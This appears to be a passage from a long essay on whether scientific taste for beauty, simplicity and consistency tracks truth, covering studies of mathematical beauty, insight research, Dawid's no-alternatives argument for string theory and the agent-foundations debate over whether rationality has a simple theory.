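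Scientists most likely learn some of their preferences and bring others with them to science. People may always prefer an argument they can take in at once, whatever the subject. Such a preference makes research easier, but scientists don't learn it from the record of past theories, so its long history is not evidence that simple theories tend to be true.

### Inconsistency as a warning sign

In *Beauty Leads to Truth*, Fu makes the narrower claim that theories with one ugly feature, inconsistency, cannot be true. A theory is inconsistent if it implies both a statement and its opposite. For example, Weinberg once proposed a small change to quantum mechanics. Experiments did not find the effects it predicted, but he thought they might be too small to detect. He was more troubled that the new theory would allow signals to travel faster than light, which contradicts special relativity.

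Fu finds it surprisingly hard to justify the claim that a contradiction cannot be true. The usual argument is that anything follows from a contradiction, which would make an inconsistent theory useless. But logicians have developed systems in which this does not happen, and physicists have used inconsistent theories successfully. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom treated energy as continuous in some steps and discrete in others, yet it gave good predictions because physicists kept the conflicting assumptions apart. Fu also rejects an appeal to a consistent final theory of physics, because the reasons for expecting it to be consistent already assume that inconsistent theories are false.

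Fu therefore argues from history that we should expect the true theory to be consistent, because inconsistent theories have been less successful than the consistent ones that replaced them. Bohr's model, for example, was less successful than quantum mechanics.

This comparison has no control group. Scientists usually replace a theory because they have found a more successful one, whether or not the old theory was inconsistent. General relativity did better than Newton's law of gravity, but that doesn't show that Newton's theory failed because it was consistent. Fu's claim would need evidence that inconsistent theories fail more often, or more badly, than consistent theories of the same period.

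Dirac's rejection of quantum electrodynamics, which Fu uses as an example, also shows how hard the principle can be to apply. Feynman shared some of Dirac's doubts about renormalization. He wrote in 1985 that nobody had proved the theory either consistent or inconsistent, and that he suspected renormalization was not mathematically legitimate. The objection was serious, but the theory's predictions were still very accurate.

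Fu is probably right that a contradiction is a good reason to look for a better theory, but one person can prove a contradiction to another whatever their tastes. McAllister's 1989 paper accordingly lists consistency among the signs of truth and not among the signs of beauty. Fu's principle doesn't help physicists choose between two consistent theories, which is when they are most likely to appeal to beauty. Fu also describes theories that nobody could alter slightly without creating a contradiction. Weinberg considered this quality beautiful, but Fu explicitly does not claim that such theories are more likely to be true.

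### Where scientists can train their taste

If taste comes from experience, it can improve only where people find out whether they were right. A mathematician who guesses that a small step in a proof will work often learns the answer within days. She does this thousands of times in a career, so her sense of which steps look right gets a lot of correction. A physicist who proposes a theory that unites the forces may wait decades for one relevant experiment, and may never learn whether his sense of beauty was reliable for this task, even if it served him well in others.

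Scientists also train their taste on one set of problems and use it on another. Physicists learned to admire symmetry from theories of the particles they could produce, and then relied on it to guess what happens at much higher energies. This works if the successful theories at those energies are also symmetric. According to McAllister, taste is least reliable when a field needs a new kind of theory, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will be.

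When new results stop arriving, familiarity and colleagues' opinions continue to shape scientists' taste, so researchers can become more confident in their shared taste without any new evidence that it is correct.

### Whether mathematicians agree about beauty

Many mathematicians believe they share a sense of beauty. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought they agree on which theorems are beautiful just as they agree on which are true. Psychologists and philosophers have recently begun to test this.

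Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein then looked for groups of adjectives that tended to get similar ratings. Apart from a group that hardly anyone used, they found four, which they interpreted as a proof's aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

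When mathematicians described proofs, "beautiful" correlated strongly with "elegant" (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), "ingenious" (0.60) and "enlightening" (0.57). Its correlation with "simple" was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Even "elegant" and "simple" correlated at only 0.15.

This result is surprising because many mathematicians have said that beauty is a kind of simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people who try to think of a beautiful proof tend to think of a simple one. The result is limited because the participants volunteered and each chose their own proof. It also can't show whether two mathematicians would agree about the same proof.

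In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians the same proof that if a finite set of points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove this, draw every line through at least two of the points. Then, from all these lines and the points not on them, choose the line and point that are closest together. If this line contained three of the points, at least two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest to the chosen point (one may lie on the spot itself). Draw a new line from the chosen point to whichever of the two is farther from that spot. The other one is then closer to the new line than the chosen point was to the old one, which is impossible because we chose the smallest distance. The old line therefore contains exactly two of the points.

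*Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs, calls this proof "simply the best". The mathematicians rated how ingenious, inspired, profound and striking it was, for a total score between 4 and 20. About 60% scored it below the midpoint of 12, and only 32% scored it above. Neither their field nor their seniority explained the differences. This is only one proof, but the editors had chosen it for its beauty.

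Sa and colleagues reached a more favourable result by instead asking people which of two equations was more beautiful. Twenty-four British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates each made 20 comparisons. The researchers used these choices to rank 20 equations by beauty for each group.

| Equation | British mathematicians | Chinese mathematicians | British undergraduates |
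|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + e^(iπ) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a² + b² = c² | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The derivative of eˣ is eˣ | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 3² + 4² = 5² | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Second Bianchi identity (from geometry) | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. In a second experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs. They too agreed fairly well, and ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes first.

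Sa and colleagues think the earlier disagreement came from the rating scale. Two people can rank ten restaurants in the same order even if one gives them all four or five stars and the other never gives more than three. If they rated just one restaurant, they would seem to disagree. This explanation is plausible, and the study of a single proof doesn't contradict it. But the correlations compare group averages, and averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals.

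A person's judgments of beauty can also change over time. Sa and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and his colleagues asked 15 mathematicians to rate the beauty of 60 equations, and then to rate them again in a brain scanner two or three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61. The second scale had only three levels, which may explain part of the change.

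Sa and colleagues also found that shorter equations tended to score higher. Scores ranged from about −1.5 to 2.4, and ten extra symbols lowered the British mathematicians' score by 0.89. The trend among the Chinese mathematicians was similar but not statistically significant. This need not conflict with Inglis and Aberdein's result, because a short equation may have a difficult meaning, and a proof that mathematicians call simple may be long or dull. In an older survey of 68 readers of a mathematics magazine, some readers marked theorems down for lacking a simple proof, and others marked theorems down for being too easy.

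People without mathematical training also agree somewhat, but much less. In an experiment by Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), 300 laypeople rated how similar four mathematical arguments were to four landscape paintings. Their answers were not random, but at most 37% of them chose the same painting as the closest match for any one argument, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment also measured similarity, and two people could agree that an argument resembles a painting without agreeing on which argument is more beautiful.

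### The influence of a famous name

Agreement can also come from people copying each other. In 2020 Inglis and Aberdein repeated their experiment on the proof about points and lines with 203 mathematicians. They told half the participants that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK* and gave the other half no source. The table shows the average aesthetic scores, out of 20, for the 194 people who answered enough questions.

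| | Knew the source | Did not know the source |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematicians | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Applied mathematicians and statisticians | 10.4 | 10.8 |

Knowing the source raised the pure mathematicians' scores by about two points and made no clear difference to the others. Sa and colleagues note that Erdős worked mainly in pure mathematics, so his imaginary book is probably better known among pure mathematicians. Their ratings of the proof's precision and usefulness did not clearly change, so they do not seem to have raised their opinion of the proof in general.

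The effect is modest, and the evidence that the two groups reacted differently is not very strong. But the experimenters only added a reference to a book, whereas mathematicians hear their teachers and colleagues praise particular proofs for years. That praise may explain some of the agreement that Rota noticed. Sa and colleagues found that equations did not score higher when their descriptions mentioned a mathematician's name. However, this test did not measure how famous each equation was, and the favourite, Euler's identity, is one of the most famous in mathematics.

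### Whether what seems right is right

None of these experiments tested whether judgments of beauty track truth. Sa and colleagues, for example, used accepted equations and published proofs, so their study could not show whether participants would find false results less beautiful. Mathematicians in Britain and China could agree completely about beauty and still be wrong to treat it as a sign of truth. A test would need beauty ratings of open conjectures, such as those in Bloom's database, collected before anyone knew the answers.

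Some psychologists have come closer to testing whether taste tracks truth by studying problems with known answers. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, showed people additions made of patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. People were more likely to accept a sum when the patterns were symmetrical, whether the sum was right or wrong, so symmetry was not simply helping them calculate.

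Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the sums are right. When the patterns are irregular, people accept 70% of the right sums and 40% of the wrong ones. When the patterns are symmetrical, they accept 80% and 50%. In this example, symmetry makes people more willing to accept a sum without making them better judges, and the share of accepted sums that are right falls slightly, from 64% to 62%.

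Reber and colleagues found that people use symmetry as a sign of correctness even when it is not one. The experimenters chose which sums would have symmetrical patterns, so the result does not show that symmetry is always an unreliable sign of correctness. In physics, symmetry may be more common among true theories than among false ones. The experiment also tested quick decisions about arithmetic, whereas a physicist has years to think about a theory.

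A feeling of sudden insight has a better record. *Compound remote associates* are puzzles that give three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and ask for a fourth that goes with each of them ("apple"). Salvi and colleagues (2016) used these and three other kinds of puzzle, and found that answers that came in a flash of insight were more often correct than answers people worked out step by step. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* reports that other researchers have found the same when people try to explain how magic tricks were done.

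*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives figures for three word puzzles. More than 400 people reported how they had reached each answer.

| Puzzle | Correct after insight | Correct after analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compound remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Insight was a useful sign of a correct answer in all three puzzles, but more than a third of the insights were wrong in two of the puzzles, and most were wrong in TriBond.

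Salvi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the answers arrive. An insight comes all at once, when unconscious thinking has finished, or not at all. Someone working step by step can stop early and guess, especially when time is short. If so, part of insight's advantage comes from bad guesses among the step-by-step answers, and it might shrink if people had unlimited time. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, also cite earlier work by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe, whose participants often gave a plausible but wrong answer while feeling very close to the solution.

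Experimenters can produce false insights deliberately. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people saw words related to a theme and then solved anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word that fitted the theme but had a different solution, and people often felt insight about the wrong word. These false insights felt weaker on average than true ones, so the strength of the feeling gives some indication of whether the insight is true. But the experiment suggests that the feeling also depends on what people already expect to find. Someone who has spent years with one kind of theory may feel a strong insight on meeting another of the same kind.

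A feeling of insight can also make unrelated claims seem truer. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, people tried to solve anagrams connected with broad statements about the world, then rated how true the statements were. Solving an anagram gave them no evidence for the statement, but they rated it truer when they had solved the anagram than when they had failed, and truest when the solution came with a feeling of insight. A second experiment varied when the anagram appeared. Insight seemed to affect the ratings only if it came at the same moment as the statement, but the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant.

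This could easily happen in research. A physicist who suddenly sees how to complete a difficult calculation has good reason to feel pleased, and may well be right about the calculation. But if the feeling also makes the theory behind it seem truer, she has become more confident in the theory without learning anything new about the world.

People solving word puzzles have the further advantage of a lifetime spent learning which words go together, and each puzzle has a single correct answer. *The Aha! Glow* reports that in open-ended creative tasks, which have no such answer, insight biases people's judgements of how good their ideas are. Choosing a new theory is usually more like these tasks than like a word puzzle, at least until someone finds a way to test the theory.

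## Arguments for believing a theory that cannot yet be tested

Physicists can correct their taste through experience only if somebody eventually tests the theories they find appealing. Nobody has been able to test string theory directly in more than fifty years, yet many physicists still think it is at least partly right. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that they have real evidence for it that doesn't depend on its beauty.

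### What string theory proposes

In string theory, electrons, quarks and the other elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings, and different vibrations appear as different particles. A string that forms a closed loop behaves like a graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, so one theory would cover gravity and the other forces.

String theory requires ten dimensions of space and time, six of which must be curled up too tightly for anyone to see. A direct test would need a particle collider the size of a galaxy, according to Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from Almost Nothing*. The extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving a universe with different properties, and nobody knows which one is ours. Branahl remarks that string theory has a simple basic ingredient but an extravagant number of dimensions and universes.

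*Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes two results that won physicists over to string theory. Theories that treat left and right differently, as nature does, are prone to contradictions called anomalies. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz calculated that the terms causing these anomalies cancel in string theory. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model black hole from the theory's ingredients and counted its possible internal arrangements. The count gave the same formula for the black hole's entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s. This agreement is impressive, but it is between two calculations, since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy.

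### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, excludes elegance, beauty and simplicity from his case. He says nobody has a clear way to measure them, and arguments based on them never refer to anything observed in the world. His own arguments start from observations about how research has gone.

One argument for believing an untested theory is that scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. A second is that the theory explains things it was not built to explain, as string theory did with black hole entropy. A third is that earlier theories in the same research tradition, supported in the same way, later passed experimental tests. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted for decades before the LHC found the Higgs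 boson. They trusted the general mechanism but left its details open.

All three observations would be likely if very few theories could solve the problem. If only one theory is possible, for instance, nobody can find a rival, and that theory has to explain everything in its area. If few theories are possible, the one scientists have found has a good chance of being right.

Dawid concedes that none of the arguments is strong alone. Scientists may have failed to find alternatives because they were not clever enough. A theory's unexpected explanations may come from a hidden link between the problems, in which case a different theory could also explain them. And a new theory may be too different from its successful predecessors for their success to be good evidence for it. He thinks the arguments can support each other, because a record of successful predictions would be surprising if scientists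 were usually missing better theories.

The record depends on which theories one counts. The Standard Model succeeded, but Dimopoulos recalls two waves of optimism about theories beyond it, both of which ended without experimental confirmation. The physicists who met each year to discuss grand unification called their 1989 meeting the last one. Dawid could reply that these theories had rivals, so the no-alternatives argument never applied to them. That is fair, but excluding them leaves few cases from which to calculate a success rate.

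### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that failing to find alternatives can raise the probability of a theory. They use four variables:

- T: the theory is adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of alternatives that fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions.
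- F: scientists have looked for an alternative and found none.
- D: the difficulty of the problem, which also covers scientists' ability and resources.

Changing the value of a parameter does not create a new alternative. The proof needs five conditions:

- Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists found none tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
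- More alternatives never make it likelier that scientists find none, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it likelier that the theory is adequate.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes both the theory's adequacy and a failed search strictly less likely.

Let yₖ be the starting probability of k alternatives, tₖ the chance that the theory is adequate if there are k, and fₖ the chance that scientists then find none. For a problem of known difficulty, the proof comes down to

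P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all pairs with i smaller than k. Neither bracket can be negative, because t and f never rise as the number of alternatives grows. The fifth condition makes at least one term positive, so T is more probable given F than it was before.

Suppose a known theory has zero, one or nine rivals, and is as likely to be adequate as each of them. A thorough search has a 30% chance of finding any particular rival.

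| Alternatives | Probability at the start | Chance the theory is adequate | Chance of finding none | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| 9 | 70% | 10% | 4% | 11% |

The theory starts with a 27% chance of being adequate (10% + 10% + 7%). If nine alternatives existed, someone would almost certainly have found one, so the failure of the search for alternatives makes that case improbable and raises the theory's chance to 64%.

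The theorem guarantees only that the probability rises, and the rise can be very small.

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough search, as above | 27% | 64% |
| Narrow search, with a 3% chance of finding each alternative | 27% | 30% |
| 50% chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find an alternative | 27% | 35% |
| 99.7% sure at the start that there are nine alternatives | 10% | 13% |

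In the third situation, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is too hard, from 50% to 79%. Scientists have therefore learned more about their own limits than about the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation and accept that scientists with different starting beliefs will disagree about how much the argument proves.

The theorem has held up well as mathematics, and it still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided one is not certain that there are. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a version that does not require the difficulty of the search to be independent of the number of alternatives. But van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical support. The conditions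 do assume that the number of possible theories affects both the outcome of the search and the theory's chances. That seems reasonable, so the more serious dispute is about how much support the argument gives. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting beliefs needed for strong support are plausible in a successful research field, but only tests can show whether a field is successful.

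### Objections from physicists

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries take the place of observations. They quote with approval Hossenfelder's remark that post-empirical science is an oxymoron. They also say that physicists may not have found the alternatives yet, or that the problem itself may be mistaken, since there may be no single theory of all four forces if gravity is a different kind of thing from the other three.

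Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objects to the word "confirmation". Bayesians say that any evidence that raises a theory's probability confirms it, however slightly, while most scientists take a confirmed theory to be one they can rely on. Rovelli thinks that blurring the two meanings let some string theorists present a speculative theory as an established one.

Dawid answers that he never meant conclusive confirmation. He says that no scientific theory has ever been established without empirical tests, and he expects that to remain true. He also limits his arguments to theories that should make testable predictions once physicists fully understand them, and to fields where other theories have passed tests. His reply answers the charge that he wants to do without experiments, but it does not show that the support for string theory is large.

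He rejects the more modest view that such arguments only help physicists decide what to work on. Fundamental physics aims at knowledge, he says, so it is worth knowing that a theory is probably right even if proof is far off, just as it is worth knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs. This is a good reason to want to know the probability, but it does not show that anyone can estimate it well.

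Rovelli's strongest objection is that every theory lacks alternatives under some set of assumptions. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival quantum theory of gravity. Its supporters also call their theory "the only game in town", because they start from different assumptions. Since the two theories are incompatible, a lack of alternatives cannot show that both are right. The search for alternatives therefore has to include theories that drop the favoured assumptions, but physicists who share those assumptions are unlikely to look for such theories.

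Rovelli also lists predictions by string theorists that failed, including a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and superpartners light enough for the LHC to find. He is astonished that the string theorist Joseph Polchinski nevertheless put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%. String theory is flexible enough to survive these failures, but each should still lower confidence in it, as with naturalness. How much depends on how strongly the theory implied the prediction, and string theory implied few of these strongly.

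### Deriving strings from general assumptions

Recent work tries to replace the failed search for alternatives with a proof that there are none. In this approach, called the bootstrap, physicists list principles that a theory should obey, such as that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one, and work out which theories remain. They usually study amplitudes, the quantities that determine how likely particles are to scatter off each other in a given way. In suitable units, the amplitude for two open strings is

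A(s, t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

where s measures the energy of the collision, t measures the momentum exchanged, and Γ is a function that extends factorials to numbers other than whole ones. Gabriele Veneziano found this formula in 1968.

*Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (2024) derives Veneziano's formula from the assumptions that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy, a property known as ultrasoftness, and that certain contributions to it cancel at an infinite series of values of t. If the amplitude only has to vanish at high energies, a family of formulas with three adjustable parameters is possible.

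In *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025), Cheung, Remmen and colleagues kept ultrasoftness but changed the other assumption. They proved that the contributions of very heavy intermediate particles must be zero at particular values of t, and assumed that no contribution has any further zeros. Only Veneziano's formula and its counterpart for closed strings, the kind that includes gravity, meet both requirements. Cheung and colleagues admit that extra zeros are allowed, and describe the formula without them as the "simplest consistent amplitude". Because simplicity is one of the premises, the proof gives no independent reason to think that nature is simple.

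Ultrasoftness was also a known property of strings. Woit (2026), in *This Week's Hype*, calls the argument sophistry because no observed amplitude suggests either assumption, and he thinks physicists chose the assumptions because they lead to strings. Cheung told Wolchover that anyone who dislikes the conclusion can say which assumption they reject. Both are right, because the proof is valid but someone who doubts string theory has about as much reason to doubt ultrasoftness.

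Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, did not assume anything so distinctive of strings. They began with a theory of point particles with the greatest possible supersymmetry. Physicists can normally choose freely how large the corrections to such a theory are at high energies. Here, given a further assumption about mirror symmetry, the sizes are linked. For example, one correction has to be two-fifths of the square of another, in units where the basic force has strength 1. Veneziano's formula satisfies this, giving 1.082 for the first and 1.645 for the second. As Elvang and her colleagues added more such constraints, the remaining possibilities narrowed towards that formula.

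This result is more surprising, but the theory leaves out gravity and has more supersymmetry than nature does. The calculation also omits some quantum effects, and the evidence that only one formula survives is numerical. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, show that such evidence can mislead. In a related problem, their computations put the value from Veneziano's formula within about one part in 10,000 of the lowest allowed for a certain quantity, suggesting that the formula was the unique minimum. They then constructed two other amplitudes with lower values. Veneziano's formula became the unique minimum only when they also required a form of ultrasoftness taken from string theory.

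Even a complete proof would cover only theories that satisfy its assumptions. Someone who gives the assumptions a 10% chance of holding in nature must give string-like scattering at least a 10% chance, but the proof doesn't establish how likely the assumptions are. The physicist Astrid Eichhorn doubts an assumption that all this work shares. She says that at the tiny distances where quantum gravity matters, space may be so far from flat that it makes no sense to speak of particles scattering. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replies that any complete theory should still predict what happens in flat space.

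Physicists could be misled about quantum gravity in the same way they were about hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and pions. Veneziano's formula for hadrons implied that they were strings, but they turned out to be quarks held together by gluons, which resemble strings only in some respects. In a comment on Woit's post, Alessandro Strumia says that bootstrapping pions likewise suggests string-like amplitudes and misses the correct theory of quarks.

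### When such arguments carry weight

Dawid's arguments do not depend on anything peculiar to physics. In any field with few tests, they deserve weight to the extent that the following conditions hold:

- Capable people have looked for alternatives, including ones that reject the field's usual assumptions, and would have gained by finding one.
- The problem is not too hard for them. If they have found several rival theories for similar problems, their failure to find one here means more.
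- Theories that earned trust in the same way were later tested, and most of them passed. The count has to include the failures, and people should decide which theories belong in it before looking at the results.
- The theory explains things that its makers did not know about or aim at, and did not adjust it to fit.
- Any proof that the theory is unique starts from assumptions that have support of their own.
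- Supporters say in advance what would lower their confidence, and lower it when that happens.

The first condition can easily fail. If a field hires only people who work on its favourite theory, the absence of rivals is little evidence that none are possible. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) therefore recommends that scientists develop competing theories, especially where they cannot rely on experiments.

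The condition about past tests is the hardest to replace, because only it shows whether this kind of trust has been deserved. Dawid and colleagues suggest that philosophers could also use the no-alternatives argument, but concede that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests from which to judge the argument's strength. Agent theory has few tests, so it faces much the same difficulty.

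## Whether a simple theory of rational agents should be expected

Agent theorists cannot point to earlier theories of theirs that passed experimental tests, so they argue about whether good reasoning has a short, exact theory. An elegant proposal has a chance of being correct and complete only if such a theory exists. The debate has run since at least 2018, mostly in essays and comments on online forums. Many of the researchers involved call the field agent foundations and hope it will help people build AI systems safely.

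### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition (at everyday speeds, mass times velocity), and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biology makes little sense without the concept of fitness, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

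Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He thought it made other ideas seem natural, such as that there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are always a serious fault. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Ngo doubted that such preferences matter much for a person who is good at avoiding these trades.

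He leaned towards comparing intelligence to fitness because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He granted that people reason well about many things evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a simple underlying principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and people don't take this as evidence that fitness has a simple formula.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that biologists study evolution with mathematics all the time. Fitness is roughly the expected number of descendants, and equations can use that number without explaining it. Suppose half the rabbits in a population have thick fur, which their young inherit. Thick-furred rabbits leave three surviving offspring on average and the others leave two. The Price equation, which another participant mentioned, gives the change in a trait's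 average as

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

if offspring inherit the trait exactly. Here z is 1 for thick fur and 0 for thin, w is the number of offspring, and w̄ is its average. The covariance is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so the share of thick-furred rabbits rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The equation is exact, but it does not explain why thick fur is worth an extra offspring. That depends on the winters, the foxes and the rest of the rabbit.

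The standard theory of rational choice works in much the same way. If the chance of rain is 30%, and a person loses 10 units of utility by getting wet and 2 by carrying an umbrella, then leaving the umbrella at home loses 3 units on average, so a rational person carries it. The theory does not explain how anyone arrives at the 30%, and much of what we call intelligence is estimating such numbers. Ngo similarly said that defining intelligence as average performance on many tasks would only measure it, not explain how it works. Both sides can therefore cite the example of fitness, depending on whether they want a theory that uses intelligence or one that explains it.

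### Whether perfect rationality makes sense

By 2020 Ngo had restated his doubt, separating the question of how far intelligence follows laws from the question of whether it has a well-defined limit, "perfect rationality". One person can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect intelligence. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens at extreme speeds, but a biologist who imagined an animal with infinitely many children would probably learn little about real animals, because "perfect fitness" does not seem to mean anything.

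Ngo himself mentioned a possible counterexample, Thomas Malthus's reasoning about population growth in the long run. A population that doubles every 25 years grows about a thousandfold in 250 years, so something must usually stop it, and Darwin took part of his idea of natural selection from this. But Malthus extrapolated population growth, which is easy to define at any size, rather than the fitness of an individual.

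Whether perfect rationality makes sense seems to depend on how fully the problem is specified. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is well defined because the rules define every legal move and who wins. For prediction in general, Putnam's proof implies that no computable method is best at everything. One can ask which method does best on average, but only after deciding how much weight to give each possible world. Solomonoff's prior supplies such weights, though they depend on the programming language used to define it. This supports Ngo's doubt about a single perfect reasoner, but exact theories of what is best for a given set of tasks and resources remain possible.

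### Kosoy's argument from Occam's razor

Kosoy approached the dispute by asking why some fields have neater theories than others. Mathematics and fundamental physics have the neatest, and theories get messier through chemistry and biology to economics. She argued that theories are messier when it takes more information to specify what they are about. No simple equation describes the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those in the universe. A theory of how continents form can be much simpler, because it does not single out any of them.

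By this reasoning, a theory of all possible minds might be short even though a theory of one human brain must be long. Kosoy called rationality even more fundamental than physics, since we use it to find the right theory of physics. She therefore thought that, by Occam's razor, we should expect a simple mathematical theory of rationality. The theory would become more complicated as the theorist specified a type of computer, then its hardware, then the agent's goals and surroundings.

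Ngo answered that using intelligence to understand physics does not make intelligence simple. For example, we use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, and mathematics is much more complicated than the game. He seems right about this step. Physicists need to reason before they can discover physics, but that does not show that reasoning has a shorter theory than physics.

Kosoy's comparison of fields is more convincing, but it shows only that we should not expect a theory to be simpler than the description of its subject. The theory may be far longer. Mathematicians can define the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, in a few lines. But looking for the shortest answer would not have led them to the complete list, which contains 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof that the list is complete takes more than 10,000 pages.

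Another participant in the debate raised a related difficulty, that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two square matrices (tables of numbers) splits each into quarters and performs eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, but his method is less obvious and needs many more additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows, splitting the quarters again in the same way, down to single numbers, cuts the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods are faster still for enormous matrices, and much more complicated. If thinking is like this, the best ways to think may have no short description.

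Kosoy replied that a theory would be possible either way. There may be a best method for multiplying matrices that people can understand, or the methods may get longer without end as they improve, in which case she expected mathematicians could prove this. In both cases they would know how a method's speed depends on its complexity, and she hoped for a similar theory of intelligence. But if agent designs also got longer without end as they improved, the theory would help very little with choosing between them. Researchers would learn from a short theory that the good designs are long, so a design's elegance would be no sign that it was good.

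### Whether the research needs a simple theory

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. Demski considered rationality more like fitness than momentum, but didn't think this made it much less worth studying. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal even though fitness has no short formula. For example, a behavior that leaves an animal with one fewer offspring can still spread if it gives a full sibling more than two extra, because siblings share half their genes. Demski wanted a theory that would explain agents as evolutionary theory explains animals.

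Demski also disputed the idea that the field studies only perfect reasoners. Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A perfect reasoner would not need it, because it would already know which statements follow from the axioms. Demski said that the method describes how a limited reasoner can improve. He conceded that it still needs a huge amount of computing power, because researchers had started with an ideal and then tried to make it practical. Ngo doubted that this approach would achieve much if the ideal itself made no sense.

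Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, worried instead about how much people can build on an imprecise theory. Programmers can add two numbers without thinking about circuits, because the circuits almost never get it wrong. Engineers have therefore been able to build programming languages on top of processors, and search engines on top of those languages. An imprecise theory like evolution supports only conclusions close to it, such as that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Suppose a design has ten layers. If each works 99% of the time, all ten work about 90% of the time, but if each works 90% of the time, that falls to about 35%.

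*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, breaks Shah's case into three premises: imprecise theories rarely support anything two or more levels above them, real AI systems are at least two levels above theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. It also distinguishes Ngo, who doubted that a neat theory exists, from Shah, who doubted that the theories researchers could find would help much. One participant answered Shah that engineers can allow for errors, as they do in computers that keep working after some transistors fail. This works when engineers know roughly how often the parts fail, and nobody has such figures for theories of agents.

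Demski's defence gives a good reason to do the research, but it weakens one reason for trusting elegant results. A physicist who expects a theory like Newton's can treat an awkward formula as a sign of error. If the correct theory of agents is more like the theories in biology, it may be awkward.

### Research without experiments

The argument resumed in August 2025, when Alex Altair tried to explain in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) why he runs no experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to state and prove theorems, and he says he can hardly imagine which experiment would help. Agents, like computations, could be made of many different materials, so he sees no need to study any particular one. The powerful agents that concern him also do not exist yet. He thinks researchers lack an understanding of the information they already have.

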